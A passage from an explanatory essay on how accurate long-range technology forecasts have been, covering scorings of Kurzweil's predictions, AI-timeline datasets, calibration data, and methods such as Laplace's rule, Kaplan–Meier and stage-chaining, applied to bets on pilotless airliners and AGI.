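In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded predictions by futurists on a Wikipedia list, including Kurzweil, using a much stricter standard. Luu counted a prediction as correct only if it was true exactly as written, and excluded any that were too vague to judge. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%.

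| Scorer | Predictions scored | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, shorter count | 108 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | For 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | About 24% |
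| Luu | 59, with dates from 1985 to 2019 | True exactly as written | 7% |

The rows are not fully comparable. Luu used a Wikipedia summary of several of Kurzweil's books, and more than half of the predictions on that list are for 2019, for which Kurzweil did worse. The difference between 86% and 42% is more informative because both figures cover predictions about 2009 from the same book.

### One prediction marked both ways

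Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would come in many sizes, from "rings and pins and credit cards" to a thin book. He marked his own prediction essentially correct, citing book-sized computers, a computer worn on the wrist, and the iPod nano music player, which was "not much larger than a credit card".

Luu marked the prediction wrong. In the Wikipedia version, people use computers "the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books", and Luu accepted only the books. Because the list uses "and" instead of "or", one correct item out of four was not enough.

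Kurzweil's original wording is slightly easier to satisfy, since it doesn't say that people in general use all four sizes. But a range that starts with rings requires at least one ring-sized computer, and he named none. The prediction was false as written but partly right, and a scorer who had split it into four predictions could have given Kurzweil one or two successes.

Splitting a prediction into parts can greatly change its accuracy score. Suppose a prediction has four parts, each with a 60% chance of coming true, independently of the others. Over many such predictions, someone who scores each part separately will report an accuracy of about 60%, while someone who requires all four parts to come true will report about 13% (0.6⁴). The gap is smaller when the parts tend to succeed or fail together, as they often do.

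Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also reward a forecaster for stating the obvious. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for the passage even though there were no intelligent roads.

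Words such as "common" and "typical" caused more disagreement. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he counted nearly that many by including the printer on the desk and every gadget in someone's pockets. Recent predictions have similar problems. A reader of jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* complained about one that seemed to forecast Nobel-level discoveries by AI in late 2026 or early 2027. On a closer reading, the prediction was only that AI would be able to do tasks that take a Nobel Prize winner hours or days.

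The volunteers may also have made mistakes. Some may not have known that a product was already on sale, which would have made Kurzweil's predictions look less accurate than they were. This could explain a few marks, but it can't explain why he counted computers carried in pockets as computers embedded in clothing.

### How to combine the judges' marks

Luu also objects to Armstrong's method of adding up all the marks. Volunteers could skip statements, so the total gives extra weight to the ones they chose to judge. Luu would instead average the marks for each statement, from 1 for true to 5 for false. In the 2020 exercise, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true" and 32 to "false".

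Skipping was a problem for the 2009 predictions because there were few volunteers and most judged only some of the statements. It probably mattered little in 2020, when 24 of the 34 volunteers judged every statement. Luu's averages are also harsh. If 80% of judges call a statement true and 20% call it false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Albright would have counted a forecast with that average as accurate.

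None of these methods measures how difficult a prediction was. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe predictions, such as continued growth of the world economy without a global collapse. Among Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the one Armstrong's volunteers rated highest was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended it because many people in 1999 expected technology to transform society. There is no good way to settle that argument without other people's forecasts from the time.

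### Other futurists

Futurists who score their own forecasts usually report that about two thirds were right. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Hines reports that 66% of a set of forecasts Hines and colleagues made in the 1990s were right, and another 22% were "essentially correct". Hines gives a figure of about 67% for Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society. Hines later reread Albright's paper and compared the effect to cold water in the face.

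Besides Kurzweil, only two futurists on the Wikipedia list had made enough clear predictions for Luu to give them a percentage, and both scored much lower than he did. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu could not pick the worst cases because Wikipedia's editors chose the list, but it consists of people who became famous for bold visions rather than ordinary experts.

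For contrast, Luu included people remembered for good predictions, and admits that this selection is biased. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who predicted trends in his own industry mostly five to ten years ahead, got 4.5 out of 9, though a more lenient scorer could have given him 7 or 8. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mainly by waiting for someone to make an extreme claim and betting against it. He won one of them, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by one month.

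Luu attributes the difference between Yegge's record and the futurists' to knowledge of the subject. Yegge knew how software companies worked, while the futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He put the gain at that time at almost half a year annually, but the American figure was about 0.2 years. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. Luu's explanation is plausible, but Luu looked for it only after seeing how a handful of forecasters had done.

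Science fiction writers may have done better. Arb Research, a consultancy, sorted old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein into three groups: unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, and ambiguous or near misses. It checked its own scoring and paid people who found errors. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy then left out the third group and concluded that the record of futurists was fine.

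Leaving out near misses makes a record look better. If 40 predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, the success rate is 50% without the near misses and 40% if they count as failures. Luu also found passages that were hardly predictions. Arb marked one of these unambiguously right, though it is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable. Even after counting near misses as failures, Luu found that the three novelists scored significantly higher than the futurists. Almost none of their predictions gave both a date and a measurable result, so their scores are a poor guide to how often dated predictions come true.

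### Dates for human-level AI

Researchers have also looked for patterns in predictions that are not yet due. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

Two popular jokes about AI forecasters have been tested against actual predictions. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. This had little support, because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated gave a date within five years of the expected death. The other joke is that AI is always about twenty years away. This had more support, because 34 of 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future.

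A cluster of predictions around "twenty years away" is a bad sign if it persists for decades, because a prediction of twenty years made in 1965 and the same prediction made in 1985 cannot both be right. But about two thirds of the predictions lay outside the cluster, and some gave dates after 2100.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, which would mean that expertise was useless for predicting when AI would arrive. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that their public data had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. The supposed experts included Brad Darrach, the Life magazine journalist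 whose quotation from Marvin Minsky is probably unreliable.

Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation:

| Forecasters | Put AI 10 to 25 years away | Put AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
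| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though each is small. Researchers trying to build general AI gave dates similar to the futurists', while others in the field were more cautious. People who expect success soon are more likely to choose that work, so the table doesn't show that working on general AI makes people optimistic. It also doesn't show which group is right.

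Armstrong and Sotala's paper also makes a weak argument that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. It took as a sign of this that the fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 looked much like the rest, with a similar cluster putting AI about twenty years away. AI Impacts explains that failed predictions are mostly short ones, because a 1980 prediction that AI would take 20 years could have failed by 2012, but one that it would take 50 years could not. If recent predictions have the same lengths as the failed ones, recent forecasters must be giving fewer long dates than earlier forecasters did.

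The dates predicted in published forecasts are probably also somewhat too early. A researcher who records every statement that AI will arrive by 2040, but ignores statements that it won't, makes the field look more optimistic than it is. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts estimates that such biases shift the median predicted date by less than ten years, and recommends giving surveys more weight than individual statements.

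The 95 predictions cannot yet provide a useful success rate. The median predicted date was 2030 in the original data, and between 2033 and 2037 after AI Impacts revised it in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Every prediction settled by 2012 had inevitably failed, because nobody had built the predicted machine.

### Accuracy over longer periods

Forecasting websites provide better data, because their users state probabilities. Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where people record predictions on any subject, and expected accuracy to fall as forecasts looked further ahead. It seemed to improve:

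| Time until the answer | Number of forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

The likely reason is that people asked easier questions about the distant future. In the following invented example, forecasters do worse on both easy and hard questions when the answer is further away:

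| | Short-range Brier score | Long-range Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Hard questions | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Overall, if 20% of short-range and 70% of long-range questions are easy | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The overall score still improves because most of the long-range questions are easy, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The PredictionBook data support this explanation, since users gave more extreme probabilities on long-range questions and mostly said the events would not happen. On the 798 Metaculus questions that Rethink Priorities examined, scores did get slightly worse with time, from 0.151 for forecasts less than a year ahead to 0.167 and 0.169 for the two longer periods.

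A clearer pattern appeared on both sites. Events happened less often than people forecast, and the gap grew with time. To measure it, Rethink Priorities took PredictionBook users with at least 25 forecasts and fitted a straight line to half of the data. For a stated probability *p*, the corrected probability is

0.940*p* − 0.015 for forecasts under one year ahead, and

0.859*p* − 0.109 for forecasts more than five years ahead.

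The correction lowers a short-range forecast of 80% to 74%. It lowers a long-range forecast of 80% to 58%, and one of 50% to 32%. The long-range correction cannot be right for small probabilities, since it turns 10% into a negative number, and the corrected long-range forecasts did not match the other half of the data very well. But forecasts tended to be too high at every range. Most questions are about whether something will happen, and people seem reluctant to give a low probability to an event that sounds plausible and has years to happen.

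The error was largest among people who had made fewer than five forecasts. Events they gave an 80% to 90% chance happened only 50% to 60% of the time. Most famous long-range predictions also come from people who have never checked their calibration over many forecasts.

All of this evidence comes from fairly short periods. Prediction markets rarely cover distant questions because traders don't want to tie up their money, and contests rarely cover them because contestants want results. Someone who makes a hundred ten-year forecasts has to wait ten years to find out how accurate they were, and another ten to test any change of method. The results would also not be independent, because an event such as the pandemic can upset many forecasts at once.

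Philip Tetlock, who has scored experts' forecasts for decades, is more pessimistic about long-range forecasts. In a passage quoted by Luu, he writes that experts' accuracy in one large study "declined toward chance five years out", and that nobody has shown an ability to forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. Technology may be easier in some respects. In 1980 it was reasonable to expect computers to keep getting smaller and faster, whereas the Arab Spring of 2011 depended on a chain of coincidences. A steady trend makes a ten-year forecast possible, but the forecaster still has to work out what people will do with the technology. Dixon roughly foresaw how cheap phone lines would become, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

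### A reasonable base rate

Outside scorers have found that between 3% and 45% of bold, long-range technology predictions came true. Fewer than a quarter of the unchallenged predictions on Long Bets succeeded, which is in the middle of this range. The higher figures of 66% to 94% all come from forecasters who scored their own predictions, so they are not suitable as base rates.

The bottom of the range is probably too low for a prediction with a single clear condition, because Luu's percentages are for celebrities who packed several claims into one sentence, which a well-written bet avoids. A range of 10% to 45% is more reasonable. A prediction's place in that range depends mainly on its field and on how far along the technology must be for the prediction to count as true.

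Forecasts about computing and communications belong near the top of the range. Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts were in those fields, and expert surveys since 2016 show a similar contrast between digital and physical tasks. For AI, even a 45% success rate may be too low an estimate, because many recent milestones came earlier than forecast.

A prediction that a technology will be in routine use should start with a lower probability than a prediction that it will be demonstrated. Kay gives the example of automated grocery and department stores, which Kahn and Wiener's institute expected. They are technically feasible, but people did not want them. Kurzweil predicted only that displays that project images onto the eye would exist, and by 2009 some soldiers were using them. If he had predicted that most people would wear them, he would have been wrong.

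These rates apply only to predictions that something will happen. Predictions that it won't happen should come true the rest of the time, or 55% to 90%. A sceptic who bets against every bold forecast without doing any research should therefore win more often than not, as Caplan did, but will be wrong about the few technologies that arrive on time.

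## Calculating a probability from the record

### Laplace's rule

The success rates of 10% to 45% apply to bold predictions on the day people make them. Craig Mundie's prediction about pilotless planes is 24 years old and has about three years left, so its chance of coming true should now be lower. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that accounts for the years that have already passed. His example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far.

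For an event that has never happened, the rule assumes that it has the same chance, *p*, of happening in every year. Nobody knows *p*, so Laplace treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The rest takes four steps:

1. For a given *p*, the chance that *n* years pass without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1 / (*n* + 1).
2. In the same way, the chance that *n* + *m* years pass without it is 1 / (*n* + *m* + 1).
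3. Once *n* years have passed without the event, the chance of *m* more is the second figure divided by the first, or (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).
4. The chance that the event happens within those *m* years is what remains, *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

The end of 2029 is three years after December 2026, so *m* is 3. If the wait for pilotless airliners began in 1947, when the C-54 crossed the Atlantic automatically, *n* is 79 and the chance is 3 / 83, or 3.6%. If it began in 2002, when Mundie made his bet, *n* is 24 and the chance is 3 / 28, or 10.7%.

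The second figure is three times the first, although the aircraft, the regulators and the deadline are the same. Counting from 2002 leaves out 55 years in which nobody removed the pilots. The count should begin when people started seriously trying to remove them, but that is hard to date. Few engineers in 1947 wanted an airliner without a pilot, and nothing changed in aviation on the day of the bet.

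The length of a "trial" can matter too. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten trials of a year each and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy by making the trials shorter and shorter until time is continuous. After *T* years without the event, the chance of it in the next *t* years is then

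1 − 1 / (1 + *t* / *T*) = *t* / (*T* + *t*).

Both seismologists now get 50%. An argument associated with the astrophysicist Richard Gott leads to the same formula. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole wait, there is a 50% chance that at least half the wait is over, and so a 50% chance that it will end within another *T* years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that Gott's argument resembles Laplace's rule.

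The new formula changes little for pilotless airliners, because there are plenty of trials in either the 79 years since 1947 or the 24 years since 2002. It gives 3.7% counting from 1947 and 11.1% counting from 2002, so the starting date matters as much as before.

### A lower chance in the first year

The starting date has so much influence because Laplace's rule begins with a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for most ambitious projects. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. By Laplace's rule, the researchers who founded the field of AI in 1956 would have had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. After 64 years of failure, the rule still gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

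Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance. If that chance is 1 / *N*, the simplest version of his method changes the formula to

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. A larger *N* works as if the world had already waited *N* − 2 extra years, so the real starting date matters less:

| Counting from | Laplace's rule | Time-invariant rule | First-year chance of 1/100 | First-year chance of 1/300 |
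|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 (automatic Atlantic crossing) | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 2002 (the bet) | 10.7% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 2023 (China certifies the EH216-S) | 43% | 50% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The last row shows how poorly the simple rules work with a short record. Sevilla and Erdil warn about this case, where people have good reason to expect a long wait but have been counting for only a few years.

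Forecasters on Metaculus gave Mundie's side a 2.5% chance in late 2025, which falls within the 1/100 column. This mildly supports their figure, but the choice of 1/100 still needs justification. One way to judge it is to convert it into a waiting time, since a first-year chance of 1 / *N* implies an even chance of success within *N* − 1 years. Choosing 1/100 and counting from 1947 implies that pilotless airliners had an even chance of arriving by 2046.

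For AGI, Davidson looked at how long comparable efforts had taken. Eleven ambitious scientific and technical projects took a median of 75 years to complete, but the list included only projects that succeeded. Davidson settled on a chance of success in the first year of between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. Using 1/300 lowered the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to about 4%. Allowing for growth in research raised it to 8%, his final estimate, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

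Davidson deliberately left out of these estimates how capable AI already was. He meant them as a starting point for someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that it had not yet succeeded. A forecaster in 2026 has much more evidence to use.

### The ratio of actual to predicted wait

Laplace's rule does not use forecasters' predictions. Another approach starts with a forecaster's date and adjusts it by how early or late similar forecasts turned out to be. The adjustment is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. The table lists eight predictions from earlier sections in order of this ratio. Three have not come true, so their ratios can only grow.

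| Prediction, and year made | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Ratio | Estimated share still unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium-type problem, 2023 | 27 | 3 | 0.11 | 7/8 = 88% |
| AI matches the best Putnam entrants, 2016 | 34 | 9.5 | 0.28 | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
| One pilot at the controls during the cruise, 2021 | 4 | 5 so far | Over 1.25 | 75% |
| A machine meets Turing's threshold, 1950 | 50 | 75 | 1.5 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
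| Ordinary people ride in Google's driverless cars, 2012 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |
| Driverless cars give most Lyft rides, 2016 | 5 | 10 so far | Over 2 | 45% |
| Machines can do any human work, 1960 | 20 | 66 so far | Over 3.3 | 45% |
| A computer is world chess champion, 1957 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 45% × 0/1 = 0% |

The five fulfilled predictions have an average ratio of 1.5, which suggests that milestones take 50% longer than forecast. This ordinary average gives late arrivals too much weight, because a ratio can be any size above 1 but can't fall below 0. For example, a milestone that takes four times as long as forecast and one that takes a quarter as long have an average ratio of 2.1, although the two errors are proportionally equal. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five ratios multiplied together, gives such errors equal weight. It is about 0.8, so the predictions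 were too pessimistic on average by this measure, but too optimistic by the ordinary average.

A forecaster would do better to use the whole spread of ratios. Richard de Crespigny's 2018 forecast put pilotless aircraft 22 years away. If they arrived by the end of 2029, they would have taken at most 12 years, a ratio of 12 / 22, or 0.55. Two of the eight predictions in the table came true that early, which would suggest a 25% chance, but both were about mathematics, and none of the three about cars and aircraft did. Three cases are too few to show how rare such an early arrival would be, but they are a better guide than the two in mathematics.

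### Predictions that have not come true yet

The average of 1.5 also leaves out the three predictions that are still unfulfilled, which already have ratios of up to 3.3. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some of its patients are still alive. They call those patients' survival times censored, because the true times are longer than the recorded ones by an unknown amount. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that two simple remedies make waits look too short. Dropping the censored cases removes mostly long waits, and counting them as ending on the last day of the study understates those waits.

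The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which researchers outside medicine also use to study other waiting times, according to *An Introduction to Survival Statistics*. It keeps each unfulfilled prediction in the calculation for as long as it has been observed. In the table, all eight predictions were unfulfilled until one came true at a ratio of 0.11, leaving seven eighths. One of the remaining seven came true at 0.28. The prediction about single-pilot cruise leaves the calculation at 1.25 because its later outcome is unknown. This doesn't change the estimated share still unfulfilled, but it means that only five predictions were under observation when Turing's came true at 1.5, so the share falls by a fifth instead of a sixth.

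The correction makes a considerable difference:

| Treatment of the three unfulfilled predictions | Average ratio | Share fulfilled within twice the predicted wait |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.5 | 80% |
| Count them as fulfilled today | 1.8 | 63% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 2.3 | 55% |

The 2.3 is fragile because, above a ratio of 3.3, it depends entirely on the chess prediction. The 55% is arithmetically more reliable, but people remember these eight predictions because they were spectacularly wrong or surprisingly right, and no formula can correct for that. Kaplan–Meier also assumes that predictions that leave the calculation would have done about as well from then on as those that stay in it. Many of the unfulfilled predictions are recent, so this assumption is doubtful if technology now moves at a different pace.

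Unfulfilled predictions also complicate scoring. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes scores that treat all dates after a cut-off as the same. If an event has not happened by a cut-off of December 2026, forecasts of 2035 and 2080 get the same score, and a forecast of 2020 gets a worse one. This avoids rewarding someone just for naming a distant date, but it can't show whether 2035 or 2080 is the better forecast.

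### Multiplying chances through the stages

A forecaster can also split an event into stages and estimate each separately. On the narrow reading of Mundie's bet, which requires scheduled airline flights, engineers have already demonstrated a small plane flying with nobody on board. Three stages remain. These numbers are only illustrations:

| Stage, by the end of 2029 | Chance if all earlier stages have happened |
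|---|---|
| A regulator lets an airline carry passengers with no pilot on board | 10% |
| An airline sells tickets for such flights | 50% |
| The flights become routine | 30% |

The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.5%. Approval matters most. Even if ticket sales were certain to follow approval, the result would only double to 3%, while a 50% chance of approval would raise it to 7.5%.

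The chance given to each stage must be conditional on passing the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that regulators will be permissive, in which case each of three stages has an 80% chance of being passed. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. The overall chance of passing any one stage is 24% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), and multiplying three of those gives 1.4%. The correct answer is 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³, or 10.3%, because passing the first stage is strong evidence that regulators are permissive, which makes the later stages much more likely to be passed.

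Such chains tend to give answers that are too low, a problem Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his chance of winning about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

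Yudkowsky blames two habits besides the failure to update on earlier successes. People forget that there may be another route to the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes any outcome look unlikely. Ten stages at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long chain of probabilities to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that each probability was already conditional on the earlier steps and that he knew of only one likely way for cryonics to work. A commenter who had taken part in a forecasting tournament added that its best forecasters used the method all the time. "Fallacy" is too strong a word, since the method gives the right answer if the inputs are correct. But conditioning dozens of guesses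 on one another is very difficult, and a chain of three or four stages is easier to check.

Mundie could also win his bet if a judge accepted sightseeing flights in an air taxi, a route that the earlier illustration put at 7%. Adding this to the 1.5% from the chain of airline stages gives about 8%, most of it from a route the chain leaves out. But adding routes can also inflate an estimate. A forecaster who lists twenty unlikely routes at 2% each reaches 33%, even if none of them is plausible.

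### When to depart from a base rate

A base rate is most useful when a forecaster knows little else. New evidence should change the estimate according to how much more likely that evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Laplace's rule, applied from 2002, gives pilotless airliners odds of 3 to 25. In 2025 the European regulator declined to accept even a reduction to one pilot at the controls during the cruise. If that decision was five times as likely in a world without pilotless airliners by 2030 as in a world with them, the odds fall to 3 to 125, a probability of 2.3%.

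Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long notable conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia stayed open. Half were solved within about 117 years, and the chance of a solution seemed to stay much the same however old the conjecture was. At that rate, a conjecture open at the start of 2020 had a 4% chance of being solved by the end of 2026, though visible progress can justify changing that estimate substantially. The sample had biases, since people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved and remember the ones that were especially hard.

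*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months. At Bergal's rate, the expected number would have been 0.3. The two lists of problems differ, but not by enough to explain a hundredfold difference. A forecaster who kept using Bergal's rate after AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025 would have been badly wrong within 16 months.

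Progress was just as visible in 2007, when six cars finished DARPA's course on the streets of an air base, yet the public waited 13 more years for a driverless taxi. Progress is better evidence when the remaining work is of the same kind as the work already done. A harder theorem needs another proof, but engineers whose cars could drive around an air base still had to make them deal with pedestrians.

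A regulator's timetable can rule out years that Laplace's rule gives the same chance as any other. For example, American rules allow five years for certifying a new airliner, and that period would end after the bet's deadline. A company's target date, such as EHang's for its first ticket sales, deserves much less weight.

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort when spending grows quickly, so Davidson also counted trials by the number of researchers and by the computing power used to develop AI. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted researchers' work and to 15% when he counted computing power. Both were growing so fast that the 16 years to 2036 would contain many more trials than a count of years suggested. The adjustment assumes that more effort brings success closer, which was not true of General Motors' spending on Cruise.

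Forecasters can easily find reasons to depart from a base rate after hearing exciting news. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend deciding in advance which observable events should prompt a reassessment. One of their examples is an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. For Mundie's bet, a sensible trigger would be a regulator allowing regular cargo flights with nobody on board.

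### Extending a trend

If a technology has followed a steady trend, a forecaster can extend that trend instead of counting past failures. Grace and colleagues noted that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been remarkably regular over long periods. They also cited a long-term study in which political experts' predictions were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolations.

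More attention to the trend would have improved one forecast in a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025. When they answered, the best score on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, was 35%. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* attributes the error partly to people who focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores in a dangerous skill.

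The same survey includes a clear failure of extrapolation. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold, from about $6.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one gives only $19.2 billion.

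Trends can also slow. A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, and Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the survey's median forecast was 88% and the best score was 81%.

For the Turing test bet, the most relevant trend is how a machine's success changes as conversations get longer, but there is hardly any data on this. LLaMa's success rate with online participants fell by nine percentage points when Jones and Bergen made the games three times as long. If it fell another nine points with every further tripling, it would go from 56% in 15-minute games to about 39% in two-hour games. But the original drop may be due to chance, and the calculation assumes the trend continues in conversations eight times as long as any in the data.

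For pilotless airliners, the clearest trend is the number of pilots on the flight deck. It has stayed at two since airlines removed the third crew member decades ago, so extending the trend to 2030 gives two pilots.
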